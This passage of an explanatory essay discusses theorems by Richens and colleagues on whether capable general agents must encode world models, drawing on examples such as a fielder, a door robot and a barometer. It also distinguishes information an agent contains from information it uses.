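The theorems fit the earlier examples of success without prediction. A fielder who keeps the ball's image rising steadily can catch balls of many speeds, so we can't work out a particular ball's speed from his rule. But if he had to bet, before taking a step, on whether the ball would land within 30 metres, he would need a forecast. The more questions like this an agent can answer correctly, the more information about its environment its policy must contain. Success at a single goal may require almost no such information, as the doorstop shows.

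Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, contrary to Brooks's view that the world can serve as its own model. They are right if they mean that a general agent must contain the information in a world model, however its designers built it. They do not show that designers have to build a model explicitly. Their theorem also does not cover much of what Brooks's robots did, because the robots had a few fixed purposes and could correct their mistakes as they went.

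The theorem also concerns abilities that an agent already has. The observer looks at the robot's first action, which it takes before touching the door. A newcomer who could learn in an afternoon how the door behaves would fail if tested before then, because she would not yet have a model of the door. Someone who, like Chollet, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill might still call her highly intelligent. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent will have to learn as it goes wherever nobody can model the environment accurately beforehand.

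The assumption that probabilities never change is another limit, and it matters most in games. A rock-paper-scissors opponent who adapts changes how likely she is to play each move. One could include her memory and habits in the state of the environment, but then the environment might have an enormous number of states, and the agent would not see all of them.

An agent that can pursue new goals in one environment may lack knowledge it would need if the environment changed. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that adapting to a wide enough range of changes requires a causal model. For example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm. A sailor who knows how the needle and the weather usually change, and what each of her own actions does, can plan for any goal without knowing whether the needle affects the weather. If somebody replaces the barometer with a faulty one, she needs to know that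 it doesn't.

### Information that an agent contains and information it uses

Suppose the door robot's designers had given it a list: flash the lamp if k is 0, 1 or 2, and ring the bell if k is 3 or more. We could extract the same estimate of 3 in 10 from its choices, but the robot would never calculate with that number. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

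In Ruffini's even broader sense, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator makes a shorter description of the world possible. He proves that the more a regulator simplifies the record of what the world does, the less likely it is to share little information with the world. If the regulator shortens the record by 100 bits, his upper bound on the probability of any particular world and regulator is about a million times lower if they share only 80 bits than if they share 100. But an object can share a good deal of information with another without predicting anything, as a key does with its lock.

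To find out whether an agent uses some information, we can change the information and see what else changes. If we alter one entry in the list, the robot gives a different answer to one question. If another robot stores the number 0.3 and calculates from it, changing the number to 0.6 will shift its answers to every question about the door. Researchers run similar tests on neural networks. They look for internal activity that seems to represent, say, the position on a game board, alter it, and check whether the network then plays as if the board had changed.

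Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to prove that an agent has a world model can be circular, because expecting the agent's behaviour to adapt correctly to such changes comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The objection is fair when the test is used to prove what every capable agent must contain, but it is weaker when we want to know how one particular robot works. Their own procedure can also miss information that an agent uses, since an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may fail too many goals for an observer to learn much from its choices.

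As with Block's conversation machine, the difference doesn't affect the score on a fixed set of goals. It matters when the agent gets a goal its designers didn't anticipate. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and a sub-goal can name any set of them. A list with an answer for each possible set would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which is more than 10³⁰, whereas a complete table of transition probabilities has 2,000. An agent with limited memory might have found some other compact rule, but if it keeps succeeding at goals nobody prepared it for, it is probably calculating from something like the transition table.
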